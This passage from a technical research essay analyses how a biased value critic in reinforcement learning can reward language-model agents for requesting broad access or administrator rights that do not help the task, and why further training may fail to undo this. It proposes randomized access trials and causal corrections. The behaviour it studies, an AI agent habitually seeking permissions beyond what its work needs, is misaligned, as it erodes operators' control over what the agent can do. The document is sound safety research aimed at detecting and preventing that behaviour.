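|---|---|---|
| Baseline for full observed returns | Cancels on average | 0 |
| GAE with λ below 1 | Over-credits actions that lead to lasting access | 0.24 × (1 − λ^n) |
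| Prediction at the end of a cut record | Over-credits access that the agent still has at the cut | 0.24 at γ = 1 |
| Action-value critic, which scores each possible action | Overrates the request for access directly | 0.24 |
| Best-of-N selection | Favors attempts with broad access | 0.24 added to their scores |
| Filtering of training data | Keeps more records with broad access | With a cutoff of 0.6, all of them and no others |
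| Critic's prediction as a reward | Pays for access again and again | 0.24 per step |
| Layers shared by critic and policy | Training the critic also changes the policy's internal features | Unknown |
| Group average without a critic | No critic error | 0 |

An action-value critic lacks a baseline's protection because its prediction varies with the action. Schulman and colleagues note that when the advantage is estimated only from such a critic, there is no equivalent of raising λ to give observed returns more weight. They expected problems like those they had found at λ = 0, where the bias was prohibitively large.

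In best-of-N selection, a system makes several attempts and a critic picks one, as the OpenHands critic did with software repairs. If all the attempts have the same access, the bonus doesn't affect the choice. If their access differs, the critic picks an attempt with broad access unless one with narrower access looks more than 24 points better. This changes the system's output without any training.

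Filtering can both help and harm. In the worked example, a cutoff of 0.6 keeps only records with broad access, and 80% of those come from the strong policy, compared with 50% of all records. A model that imitates the kept records may well become more competent. But every agent in those records has broad access, and if the records include the requests that led to that access, the model will learn to make similar requests.

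The effect of sharing layers between the critic and the policy is harder to assess. Schulman and colleagues suggested that the two could learn faster by using the same features of the input. Training the critic to detect access would then make that information easier for the policy to use, even if the advantages were correct, but it would not by itself make the policy seek access.

Group averages don't rely on a critic, so they can't pass a critic's errors on to the policy. If asking for access lowers success by 2 points, attempts that include the request will score lower on average, and the update will discourage it. However, credit is assigned less precisely. As Wei and colleagues point out, every action in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a useless request in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This averages out over many attempts, but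 it adds noise.

### Cases where a critic's errors changed behavior

The clearest evidence that this kind of error can affect a language model's behavior comes from changes in answer length. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated why PPO often failed on math problems that need a long chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Soon after training began, their model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule that checked the final answer, so there was no obvious reason for it to favor short responses.

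Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic. Following common practice, they had initialized it from a reward model, which had learned to score only complete responses and gave lower scores to incomplete ones. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response went on, regardless of its quality. This inflated the advantages of early tokens, and they conclude that the bias made the responses shorter.

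The error formula suggests how this happens. If a critic underrates every unfinished response by a fixed amount, b is negative for all of them, and a token that continues the response loses credit relative to one that ends it. With λ = 0.95 and an underestimate of 0.24, continuing for another 100 tokens would lose nearly 24 points. The critic overrated finished responses relative to unfinished ones, much as a confounded critic overrates having access.

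In the remedy, called VC-PPO, the researchers first trained the critic on observed returns from one fixed policy until its predictions settled. When they began updating the policy, they set λ to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learned from real outcomes, and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. After the initial critic training, the collapse in length no longer occurred.

Yuan and colleagues report that these fixes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but the first score comes from plain PPO with a response limit of 8,000 tokens, and the second is VC-PPO's best result, with a limit of 16,000. With 8,000 tokens for both, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8 under the same limit.

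The ablations in *VAPO* support this account. The full method scored 60, compared with 5 for plain PPO. Removing the initial critic training lowered the score to 11, and removing the separate settings of λ lowered it to 33. With a fixed λ for the policy, instead of one that adapts to length, it was 45. The two papers share several authors and a base model, so their results are not independent.

These results also explain why developers don't simply set λ to 1 everywhere. In VC-PPO, with the critic's own λ fixed at 1, the policy's setting had a large effect:

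| λ for the policy's advantages | AIME score |
|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.00 | 29.4 |

Raising λ from 0.99 to 1 would remove the bias from a confounded critic, but it lowered performance by 12.5 points here. Wei and colleagues found that the size of the loss depends on the amount of data. On mathematics, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO when each update used about 1,000 or more attempts, but it only tied with the versions that relied less on the critic. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the case for bootstrapping weakens as data increase.

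*Best Practice Critic Optimization* found another danger in bootstrapping. In a test on 1,460 problems that the initial model could already solve, training was stable at λ = 1 but became unstable at λ = 0.99. This was partly because the critic predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and limiting its output to that range helped. That limit would not correct a confounded critic, which might predict 0.84 when the true value is 0.60, because both values are within the range.

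Training the critic on real outcomes would not stop it from assigning higher values to access either, because the pooled records contain the 24-point gap. The initial training in VC-PPO would avoid the problem only because all its data came from one policy.

### When advantages weaken a false clue

The critic has been the source of the error so far, but *Breaking Habits* argues that subtracting a critic's prediction can also help a policy avoid false clues that come from its own habits. Its theorem concerns a critic that ignores part of the state, such as whether the agent has a key. Among the cases this critic treats as alike, rarer combinations of state and action tend to have larger advantages, so they have more effect on training.

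In the paper's example, an agent is one step from the door in the Key2Door maze. The critic's input includes the agent's location but not the key. Moving right earns 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance of taking the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
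| 90% | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

As the policy improves, the agent almost always has the key at this point. If training used raw returns, nearly every example would train the agent to move right without showing that the key matters. When training uses advantages, these common cases have almost no effect and the rare failures have a large one.

Experiments in the three mazes that Suau and colleagues had used supported this reasoning. PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in both the original and altered mazes, while agents that learned from action values without a baseline did well only in the originals. The benefit disappeared when the researchers normalized the advantages by subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Many PPO implementations do this by default, and the paper suggests that this is why PPO agents failed in the earlier experiments.

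*Best Practice Critic Optimization* gives a separate reason to avoid normalization. A nearly optimal policy should have small advantages, but dividing them by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining noise.

This protection has limited relevance to acquired influence. The theorem assumes that the return after each action comes at least partly from observed outcomes, and it no longer holds in its current form if a network estimates the entire return. Bootstrapping moves training toward that case. The mazes don't link access to competence, and *Breaking Habits* draws no conclusions about more complex settings. Large advantages for rare cases also help only if those cases occur, and a policy that never has broad access while it is weak provides no examples of access failing to help.

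### How an estimate becomes a cause of selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI system as a collection of patterns that affect its actions. It holds that training strengthens a pattern to the extent that the behavior it produces causes that strengthening. For example, a habit of passing tests grows stronger because passing tests raises the reward, which drives the update.

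On this view, training does not reinforce a habit just because the habit correlates with reward, which is why it does not reinforce editing the log file in the essay's example. By the same reasoning, training should not reinforce a habit of seeking useless access just because successful agents tend to have access. If the habit also wastes time, training should weaken it.

This is correct for the idealized training that the essay assumes, in which reward alone determines what training strengthens. A footnote sets aside "quirks in RL algorithms" as another possible influence, and bootstrapping from a critic is an important example. A request for access raises the critic's prediction, which raises the estimated advantage, which strengthens the habit of asking. Unlike the log file, the critic's estimate feeds directly into the update, so access-seeking reinforces itself even if it has no effect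 on the reward.

Redwood Research's follow-up essay, *Fitness-Seekers*, comes close to this point. It notes that basic policy-gradient training strengthens each action according to the return that follows it, which can differ from the episode's total reward. It adds that details such as clipping in PPO can give actions in the same episode slightly different incentives. With bootstrapping, the update uses an estimated advantage instead of the observed return, so the critic's mistakes affect the update.

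None of this requires an agent that wants power or understands how its training works. A policy could learn a fixed habit of asking for administrator rights at the start of every task because those requests received positive advantages. It could also learn a broader tendency to seek access, which might carry over to situations that training never covered. The advantage calculation alone doesn't determine which of these a network learns.

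## Whether further training corrects the mistake

The mistake could correct itself with further training. A critic that overrates access trains both weak and strong policies to seek it. If the weak policies get it, broad access becomes poorer evidence of competence, and a critic refitted on the new records should lower its estimate of what access is worth.

In the worked example, suppose the strong policy keeps broad access in 80% of its tasks while the weak policy's share rises. Access still has no effect on success.

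| Weak policy's share of tasks with broad access | Success with broad access | Success with narrow access | Gap in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 72% | 48% | 24 |
| 50% | 65% | 51% | 13 |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If the weak policy's share went on rising to 95%, the gap would be −14 points, and the critic would start to undervalue access.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this argument for a formula that scores people. Its example is a university whose records show that applicants do better if their parents drive expensive cars. If the university starts to favor such applicants, others will rent expensive cars for the visit day. Renting a car doesn't improve anyone's studies, so the correlation weakens and the university gives cars less weight. In the formal model, each person has a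 limited budget for changing their features and uses it on whichever feature raises their score most per unit of budget. The scorer periodically refits a linear formula to all the data so far. The scorer's estimate of a feature's true effect becomes more accurate as more people change that feature.

The proof assumes that the part of the result the features don't explain averages zero, whatever values the features take. If the critic's input omits competence, then competence is a hidden common cause and breaks this assumption. Access-seeking by weak policies then reduces the false association, but removes it only if the weak and competent policies end up with equal access. The theorem better fits a case where the critic can identify each policy but has never seen the weak one with broad access. In that case, access-seeking supplies the missing examples.

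Weak policies may not catch up, either. When a developer trains a single policy, later checkpoints are usually more competent, and false credit also makes them seek access more. Suppose three successive checkpoints succeed at 40%, 60% and 80% of their tasks and have broad access in 20%, 50% and 80% of them. In a log with equal numbers of tasks from each checkpoint, the success rate is 16 percentage points higher with broad access, so training has produced the correlation it was supposed to remove.

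### Old records and late results

Old records slow the correction. If the critic's data contain one batch from before the weak policy gained access and one of the same size from after, the gap falls from 24 points to 13. With nine new batches for each old one, it falls to 3. With ten old batches and one new one, it falls only to 22.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) compares keeping old data with discarding it when a language model trains partly on fresh data and partly on its own output. If each batch is half fresh and the developer trains only on the latest batch, the initial error halves every round, so 0.1% of it remains after ten rounds. If the developer keeps all the data, starting from a pool the size of one batch, 34% remains, by Hardt's formula. A critic with bootstrapped targets also learns partly from its own output, so keeping old targets might similarly slow its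 correction.

Older data can help when the environment changes slowly. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) study users who take several rounds to adapt to a new policy. Their method deploys the same policy repeatedly before retraining and combines the samples from those deployments. In simulations, it converged significantly faster than earlier methods. The combined samples all come from one policy, so they would not add variation in competence.

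Late results cause a different problem. Suppose the weak policy's access has reached 80%, but the latest completed tasks date from when it was 50%. A critic fitted to those tasks still learns a 13-point gap, although the current gap is zero. Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps this lag short for feedback that arrives within an hour, but it can't shorten the wait for results that take weeks.

Even results that arrive quickly may not correct a critic that relies on bootstrapping. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) describe the "corrective feedback" that normally fixes errors when a model learns from real outcomes. A policy tries the actions that the model overrates, the results are worse than predicted, and the model lowers its estimates. With bootstrapped targets, visiting a state more often doesn't help if the estimates for later states are wrong.

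Kumar and colleagues use the example of a tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each fork and receives a reward at the end of a branch. The agent visits the top of the tree on every attempt but each end only occasionally. Training therefore updates the top most often, using estimates from lower down that it has had little chance to correct. They prove that for some problems of this type, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. In their experiments on small artificial problems, errors sometimes persisted even though the learner received every possible transition. Sparse or noisy rewards made learning worse.

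These results concern methods that learn a value for each action, so they don't show how often a language-model critic would fail. But an agent that takes many steps before receiving a single pass or fail also has a sparse reward. If the critic overrates every state in which the agent has broad access, the correction has to start at the end of the task and work backward. Training the critic on observed returns, as VC-PPO does, avoids this problem.

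### When overseers still reward competence

The weak policy may ask for access more often without getting it. If overseers keep granting access according to track record, the weak policy's share of tasks with broad access can stay at 20% however many requests it makes. The new records then have the same 24-point gap as the old ones, so refitting the critic on them changes nothing.

Research on performative prediction, which studies models that influence the data they later train on, helps explain why. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which guarantees that repeated retraining settles down if

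ε·L/γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, L how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and γ how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if any of the theorem's conditions fails. A neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature as a function of the network's weights, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover most critics.

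When retraining converges, it produces a model that best predicts the data its own deployment produces, which need not be a causal estimate. A critic that predicts 72% success with broad access and 48% without it already fits this description if overseers don't change their rule. Hardt proves that, under suitable conditions, retraining converges toward the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal. His example is the quality of a video, as opposed to the extra viewing time it gets because a platform predicted that people would watch it. But a confounded association can be just as stable, as long as overseers keep recreating it.

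The critic can do even worse if operators record results only for agents they trust. Valdrighi and colleagues give an example with two types of loan applicant, one making up 90% of applicants and the other 10%, all of whom would repay. Their model is so simple that favoring the smaller group means disfavoring the larger one. Trained on everyone's results, it would favor neither group. But if the lender accepts only the smaller group, it sees only that group's repayments, and retraining pushes the model as far in the group's favor as its limits allow. This happens even though the applicants don't respond to the model. An operator that gave no work to agents with narrow access would similarly never learn how well they could do.

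### When nearly every agent has access

If every agent always has broad access, the records contain no results from agents with narrow access. No data would then correct the critic's estimate for narrow access, which could remain too low. Hardt's convergence results don't apply to this case, because they require every kind of input to keep appearing in the data.

A few exceptions may not correct the mistake. Suppose the strong policy has broad access in 99% of its tasks and the weak one in 95%. In every 1,000 tasks, 30 have narrow access, and the weak policy still performs 25 of them. Success is 60% with broad access and 47% with narrow access, a gap of 14 points before rounding. The association between access and success has shrunk by little more than two-fifths, and only 3% of the records come from tasks with narrow access.

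When the agent almost always seeks access, it is also harder to discover that doing so makes outcomes worse. In the earlier example, the developer needed about 9,600 attempts, half of them with the request, to detect the 2-point drop caused by asking for administrator rights. If the agent skipped the request only 1% of the time, the developer would need about 240,000 attempts.

### When influence changes the measured reward

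Influence can also raise an agent's measured reward without making it better at the work. A trusted agent may receive easier tasks or more tolerant users, or gain a say in how its work is graded. Suppose easier tasks add 10 points to the success rate of any agent with broad access. Once the weak policy has as much access as the strong one, the confounding disappears, but agents with broad access still score 10 points higher than they would without it. A perfectly randomized test of access would show the same difference if the easier tasks came with the access.

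A critic that assigns those 10 points to access is correct about the reward. The fault lies in what the developer measures, so better statistics will not remove the preference. A critic-free method such as GRPO will not remove it either if the measured benefit appears in the scores it compares. Comparing agents on the same tasks with independent grading would show whether the benefit reflects better work.

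The critic's own predictions can create part of the effect. Suppose access truly adds 5 points, and operators send easier work to agents in proportion to the critic's predicted benefit, so that each predicted point adds another half point of measured success. Hardt's simplest model then gives

next estimate = 5 + 0.5 × current estimate

Starting from 24 points, the estimates would be 17, 13.5 and 11.75, and would settle at 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. Half of that final estimate comes from access and half from the operators' response to the prediction. If access had no effect of its own, the estimate would halve each round toward zero. But if each predicted point added a full point of success, the operators' response to an initial mistake of 24 points would produce the predicted 24 points, and the estimate would never shrink.

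### Learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner takes advantage of its effect on future data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

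The researchers built two simple tests in which a learner was meant to consider only the present but could do better later by acting differently now. In one, predicting a value above 0.5 for one quantity made another easier to predict at the next step. In the other, the learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Ordinary learners almost never exploited the future benefit. Many did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A developer who keeps choosing the checkpoint with the best deployment results applies similar selection.

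The news simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type, and their loyalty depended on how much they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. So a more capable learner may be more likely to benefit from changing its users, at least in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues designed to make such changes possible.

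One further experiment is closer to the critic's mistake. A learner estimated the average immediate reward of each action in the dilemma without seeing its own previous action. The rewards were:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the immediate reward, so a learner concerned only with that reward should defect. But the previous action is a hidden common cause, like competence. It affects the reward and, through the learner's habits, tends to match the current action. Since the reward is lower after a defection than after cooperation, this lowers the average reward for defecting and raises it for cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to value both actions at about −0.07 and mostly cooperated. The mistake persisted when the researchers extended the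 runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

This failure occurred only when the learner began with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its first round followed cooperation. Without this unusual start, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that more data from a learner's own behavior can fail to correct a confounded value, but not that this is common.

Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each inherits the effects of another's actions. It prevented the mistaken cooperation in all 30 runs and greatly reduced the problem in both tests with population-based training. It did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation with population-based training. They suggest the method suits that setting poorly because the copies diverge and come to need different recommendations.

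### Whether the habit outlives the error

Correcting the critic doesn't immediately correct the policy. In a simple policy with one adjustable probability p of requesting access, the average change in the log-odds of a request is proportional to

p·(1 − p)·A

where A is the estimated advantage of requesting access over continuing with the work. In the earlier example with λ = 0.95 and 100 steps remaining, A was +21.9 points. With an accurate critic it would be −2.0. If the false credit took p from 10% to 90%, returning to 10% would need about 11 times as many updates of the same kind. If requesting access cost nothing, A would be zero and training would have no reason to remove the habit at all.

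Studies of language models suggest that reinforcement learning tends to preserve such habits. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning favors those closest to the starting policy. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to its use of on-policy data. Both papers study how models retain useful abilities, but a needless request that doesn't reduce reward could survive for the same reason.

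Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether early goals persist. They used PPO to train agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape. They trained 12 agents on a single goal and another 96 on one goal and then a second, with 3 million steps for each goal. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

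The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs with a clear preference. Agents were still attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second. For example, an agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the cross.

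Early values also affected later learning. When the old and new goals shared a feature, such as the color red, further training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new shape. Similarly, an agent that first learned to value access might learn less about what else its later tasks required if access usually accompanied success on them.

To predict these preferences from the training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten hidden variables, w, in place of its 4.8 million network parameters. An object with features φ has the value

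v = φ·Sw

where the matrix S describes how readily the agent learns each feature and confuses it with others. The predicted probability of reaching the goal is σ(v). The method simulates training by repeatedly changing w in the direction

(1 − τv)·σ(v)·(1 − σ(v))·Sᵀφ

where τ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ, or about 1.43 with the fitted τ of 0.698.

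A simplified case shows why values persist. Suppose all values start at zero and the agent learns every feature equally well without confusing any. Training on a blue diamond raises the values of blue and diamond to about 0.72 each. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 0.72 each and leaves the first two unchanged, because the second goal contains neither of them. If the first goal is a red diamond instead, the red cross already has a value of 0.72 when the second stage begins. Training then adds only 0.36 each to red and cross, so cross ends up with half the value it has when the first goal is a blue diamond.

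Brown and Young fitted the method to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut comparisons, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.1% for one that left out the order of the stages. Including the earlier stages therefore improved the predictions. Their order explained little of the overall variation, though it had strong effects when the two goals shared a feature.

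In the basic two-stage experiments, the first goal was absent during the second stage, so nothing penalized the agent for still valuing it. When an unrewarded object is present, the equation gains a term that lowers the value of that object's features. By analogy, later training should weaken access-seeking more if it includes tasks where access is available but useless. The analogy is limited because Brown and Young changed the rewarded goal instead of correcting a critic. They also used one type of network, with a single run per training history.

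### When to expect correction

Further training should correct the critic if weak policies obtain broad access, enough agents of each kind still work without it, and recent observed results outweigh old records and bootstrapped estimates. It should then correct the policy if seeking access reduces reward and the agent skips it often enough for training to detect the difference. A fast loop around a single checkpoint comes closest to meeting the conditions for correcting the critic, but it also has the least confounding between policies to correct.

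Further training is unlikely to correct the mistake if an operator promotes agents on their track record and trains the critic on a long log from several models without identifying them, because each new batch renews the association between access and competence. Correction is also unlikely once nearly every agent has access. If access raises the measured reward through easier tasks or more lenient grading, further training should strengthen the critic's preference for access.

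## Measuring the effect of influence and changing the training

Assigning access at random is the surest way to find out how much of the extra value a critic assigns to access is justified. A developer can then correct the critic, change the policy update, or leave both alone.

### Assigning access at random

The operator first picks two levels of access that would be safe for every policy in the trial, such as permission only to read a repository and permission to run its tests as well. When a task arrives, software chooses one of the levels at random, with equal probability, and records the choice before the agent starts. Both groups draw tasks from the same queue, and the graders don't know which level an agent had, so the level of access can't affect how hard the assigned tasks are or how leniently the work is graded.

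Because the coin ignores competence, strong and weak policies make up the same share of both groups, apart from chance. The difference in success rates therefore estimates the causal effect of access for that mix of policies and tasks. The developer also averages the critic's predictions in each group just after the assignment. The false bonus is the gap in predictions minus the gap in results:

b = (V_broad − V_narrow) − (G_broad − G_narrow)

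where each letter stands for a group's average. In the worked example, the critic that doesn't know the policy predicts 72% and 48%, while both groups succeed 60% of the time, so b is 24 points. If access really adds 5 points, the predictions differ by 29 and the results by 5, which again leaves 24. The comparison has to use the level that the coin assigned, whether or not the agent used its permissions, because competent agents may use them more.

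With 1,000 tasks in each group, the measured effect has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a 24-point error. The developer would need about 13,000 tasks in each group to detect the 1.2-point gap between two similar checkpoints.

Such a trial can't measure the effect of permissions that are too dangerous to grant at random, and those may be the ones where a false bonus matters most. Withholding access is usually safer than granting it, so an operator could take the tasks that would normally get broad access and withhold it from a random tenth of them. In the worked example, tasks would succeed 72% of the time with or without the broad access. This version measures the effect only where the operator already trusts the agent, and it gives up whatever work the missing access would have made possible.

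### Editing the critic's input

The developer can run an easier check without new tasks by taking a stored state, changing only the lines that list the agent's permissions, and running the critic on both versions. Suau and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the signal in their maze, as did Lee with the drone's last command.

In the worked example, the edit moves the uninformed critic's prediction by 24 points and doesn't change the prediction of a critic that is given the policy. But the edit also moves the uninformed critic's prediction by 24 points at a company where broad access does raise success from 48% to 72%, and in that case the shift is correct. The test therefore measures how much the critic relies on the permission list, but only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether that reliance is justified.

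Edits can also produce impossible inputs. If the transcript shows an agent running tests that the edited permission list forbids, the critic was not trained on any such case, and its prediction may be uninformative. Editing only the first state of a task, before the agent has used any permission, avoids this problem but misses signs of access that appear later. The randomized trial can show whether the critic relies on those later signs if the developer also compares predictions later in the task, though by then a higher prediction may partly reflect real progress.

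Input editing is therefore most useful for screening. A developer can repeat it at every checkpoint and reserve randomized trials for the permissions that change the predictions most.

### Arbitrary success and near misses

Social scientists have long asked how much of a person's success comes from ability and how much from earlier success. In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues tested this on four websites by giving a little success to people they had picked at random. Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, and Time's *This is what actually predicts success* report these results:

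| Website | What the researchers gave | Later success | With the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kickstarter | A small donation to 100 of 200 projects | Attracted more funding | 70% | 39% |
| Wikipedia | An award to some highly productive editors | Received another award | 40% | 31% |
| Change.org | A dozen signatures for 100 of 200 petitions | Gained at least one more signature | 66% | 52% |

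On the fourth site, Epinions, product reviews that the team had rated "very helpful" still had more positive ratings than the others two weeks later.

The recipients were no better than the rest on average, so position itself caused the difference. This is evidence that influence can have a real effect. But the experiments measured success by other people's money or approval, and they don't show that a donation made any project better.

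A follow-up on Kickstarter varied the amount of help. Of the projects that received no donation from the team, 32% got further funding, compared with 74% of those that received one donation and 87% of those that received four. The first donation added 42 percentage points and the next three added 13, so estimating the effect of a third level of access from a trial with only two could be badly wrong. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that such help has much more effect on people who start with very little.

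Sample size also affected whether the experiments detected an effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later noted that the extra signatures had not significantly changed the signing rate for the 200 petitions. When they posted 400 closely matched petitions and varied the number of signatures more widely, signing rose steadily with the number given. Yong also quotes Duncan Watts, who studied social networks at Microsoft Research, cautioning that these systems are simple compared with careers or financial markets.

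It is hard to assign careers at random, but a funding cutoff comes close. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant for recent PhDs that went to every applicant above a fixed rank. They compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers, whose review scores were nearly identical. Later, 26% of the winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding than the losers, not counting the first grant.

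Publications, citations and a combined measure of the two showed no jump at the cutoff, so the first grant doesn't seem to have made its winners measurably more productive. Part of the funding gap between narrow winners and narrow losers arose because more of the winners applied for the later grant (59%, compared with 40% of the losers). Bol and colleagues calculate that the €180,000 is 40% of the funding gap between the best and worst applicants. The other 60% could reflect ability, among other things.

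Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) separate the two parts more clearly in a larger replication covering 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. Of the people who had won early funding, 26% won later funding, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. The researchers attribute about 3 points of the 11-point gap to the early grant, though this estimate is uncertain (p = 0.087), and the rest to confounding.

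An operator who promotes agents by score could make the same comparison without running an experiment, but only if the score is fine-grained enough. Under the earlier rule, which grants broad access after at least two successes in three trial tasks, agents with exactly two successes would later succeed 63% of the time and agents with exactly one 47%, even if access had no effect. The strong policy is much more common among agents with two successes than among those with one, so most of the confounding remains.

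### When a track record is both a result and a cause

A trial or a cutoff isolates the effect of one decision about access. Over months, though, an agent's access affects its results, and its results affect its next level of access. Epidemiologists found the same problem when studying factory workers. People in poor health tend to leave work early, so the workers with the longest exposure to a hazard are disproportionately healthy. Buckley, Keil and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evolving Methods for Inference in the Presence of Healthy Worker Survivor Bias* that this can make an exposure seem less harmful than it is, or even beneficial. The agents with the longest history of broad access are likewise survivors, because operators restrict or replace those that fail.

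Simple corrections only partly work. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* lagged exposure by 21 years, which reduces the bias but can't account for workers who had left more than 21 years earlier. James Robins described the underlying problem in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. Leaving work ends a person's exposure and is also a sign of a higher risk of death, and earlier exposure may have caused the person to leave.

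A track record is partly a result of past access and partly a cause of future access. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons not to hold such a variable fixed. Holding it fixed blocks part of the effect of earlier exposure, and it can create a false association between that exposure and other causes of the outcome.

A two-task version of the worked example shows the second problem. A coin flip determines each agent's access on its first task, where broad access raises the strong policy's success rate from 70% to 90% and the weak policy's from 30% to 50%. The operator then grants broad access for the second task 80% of the time after a success and 20% of the time after a failure. Access has no effect on the second task, where the strong and weak policies succeed at their usual rates of 80% and 40%.

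Agents with broad access on the second task succeed about 10 points more often than those with narrow access. Comparing only agents with the same first result removes this false gap. But the same adjustment makes access on the first task look harmful:

| Access on first task | First result | Share of that access group | Success on second task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Broad | Success | 70% | 65.7% |
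| Broad | Failure | 30% | 46.7% |
| Narrow | Success | 50% | 68.0% |
| Narrow | Failure | 50% | 52.0% |

Early access has no true effect on performance in the second task, but it seems to lower that performance by 2 points among agents that succeeded at the first task and by 5 among those that failed. This is because an agent that succeeded without help is more likely to be strong.

Robins's g-methods avoid the mistake by averaging over the results that each level of access would have produced. For first-task access a₁, first result r and second-task access a₂, one of these methods, g-computation, uses

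E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = Σ_r E[Y | a₁, r, a₂] · P(r | a₁)

where Y is success on the second task. For broad access on the first task this gives 0.7 × 65.7% + 0.3 × 46.7% = 60%, and for narrow access 0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 52% = 60%. The calculation never needs to know which policy is which. It works because the operator's decision depended only on the recorded first result, so competence could affect access only through that record.

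Another g-method, described in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000), weights each record in inverse proportion to the probability of the exposure it received. An agent with broad access after a failure would count four times as much as one with broad access after a success, because the operator grants it a quarter as often. A third method, g-estimation, finds the effect size that, when subtracted from the outcomes, leaves them unrelated to exposure among people with the same history. *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, a study of medical radiation workers, used g-estimation because weighting can introduce bias when nobody is exposed after leaving work. Agents that an operator has shut down present a similar difficulty.

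These methods depend on assumptions that an access log may not satisfy:

- The log must contain everything that influenced the access decision and also predicts later success. An operator's private impression of an agent would break this.
- Agents with the same history must sometimes receive different levels of access. If every success led to promotion and no failure did, the log would contain no basis for comparison.
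- The statistical model must be approximately right.
- One agent's access must not change another agent's results.

*Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers* warns that g-computation is more sensitive to a wrong model than standard regression. Its researchers checked their model by simulating the exposures that had occurred and comparing the predicted deaths with the real ones. A developer could do the same with past access decisions, but a good match would not prove that the log contains every common cause. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) observe in *Causal Machine Learning* that causal assumptions often can't be tested with the data at hand.

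Researchers also often skip these methods. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a review of studies of medical radiation workers, found that only three of the studies (18.8%) tried to correct for the survivor effect. All three treated changing circumstances as fixed from the start.

### Telling the critic which policy is acting

If competence is what the critic lacks, the direct remedy is to supply it. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) defines a critic that takes a policy π as an input alongside the state s:

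V(s, π) = V^π(s)

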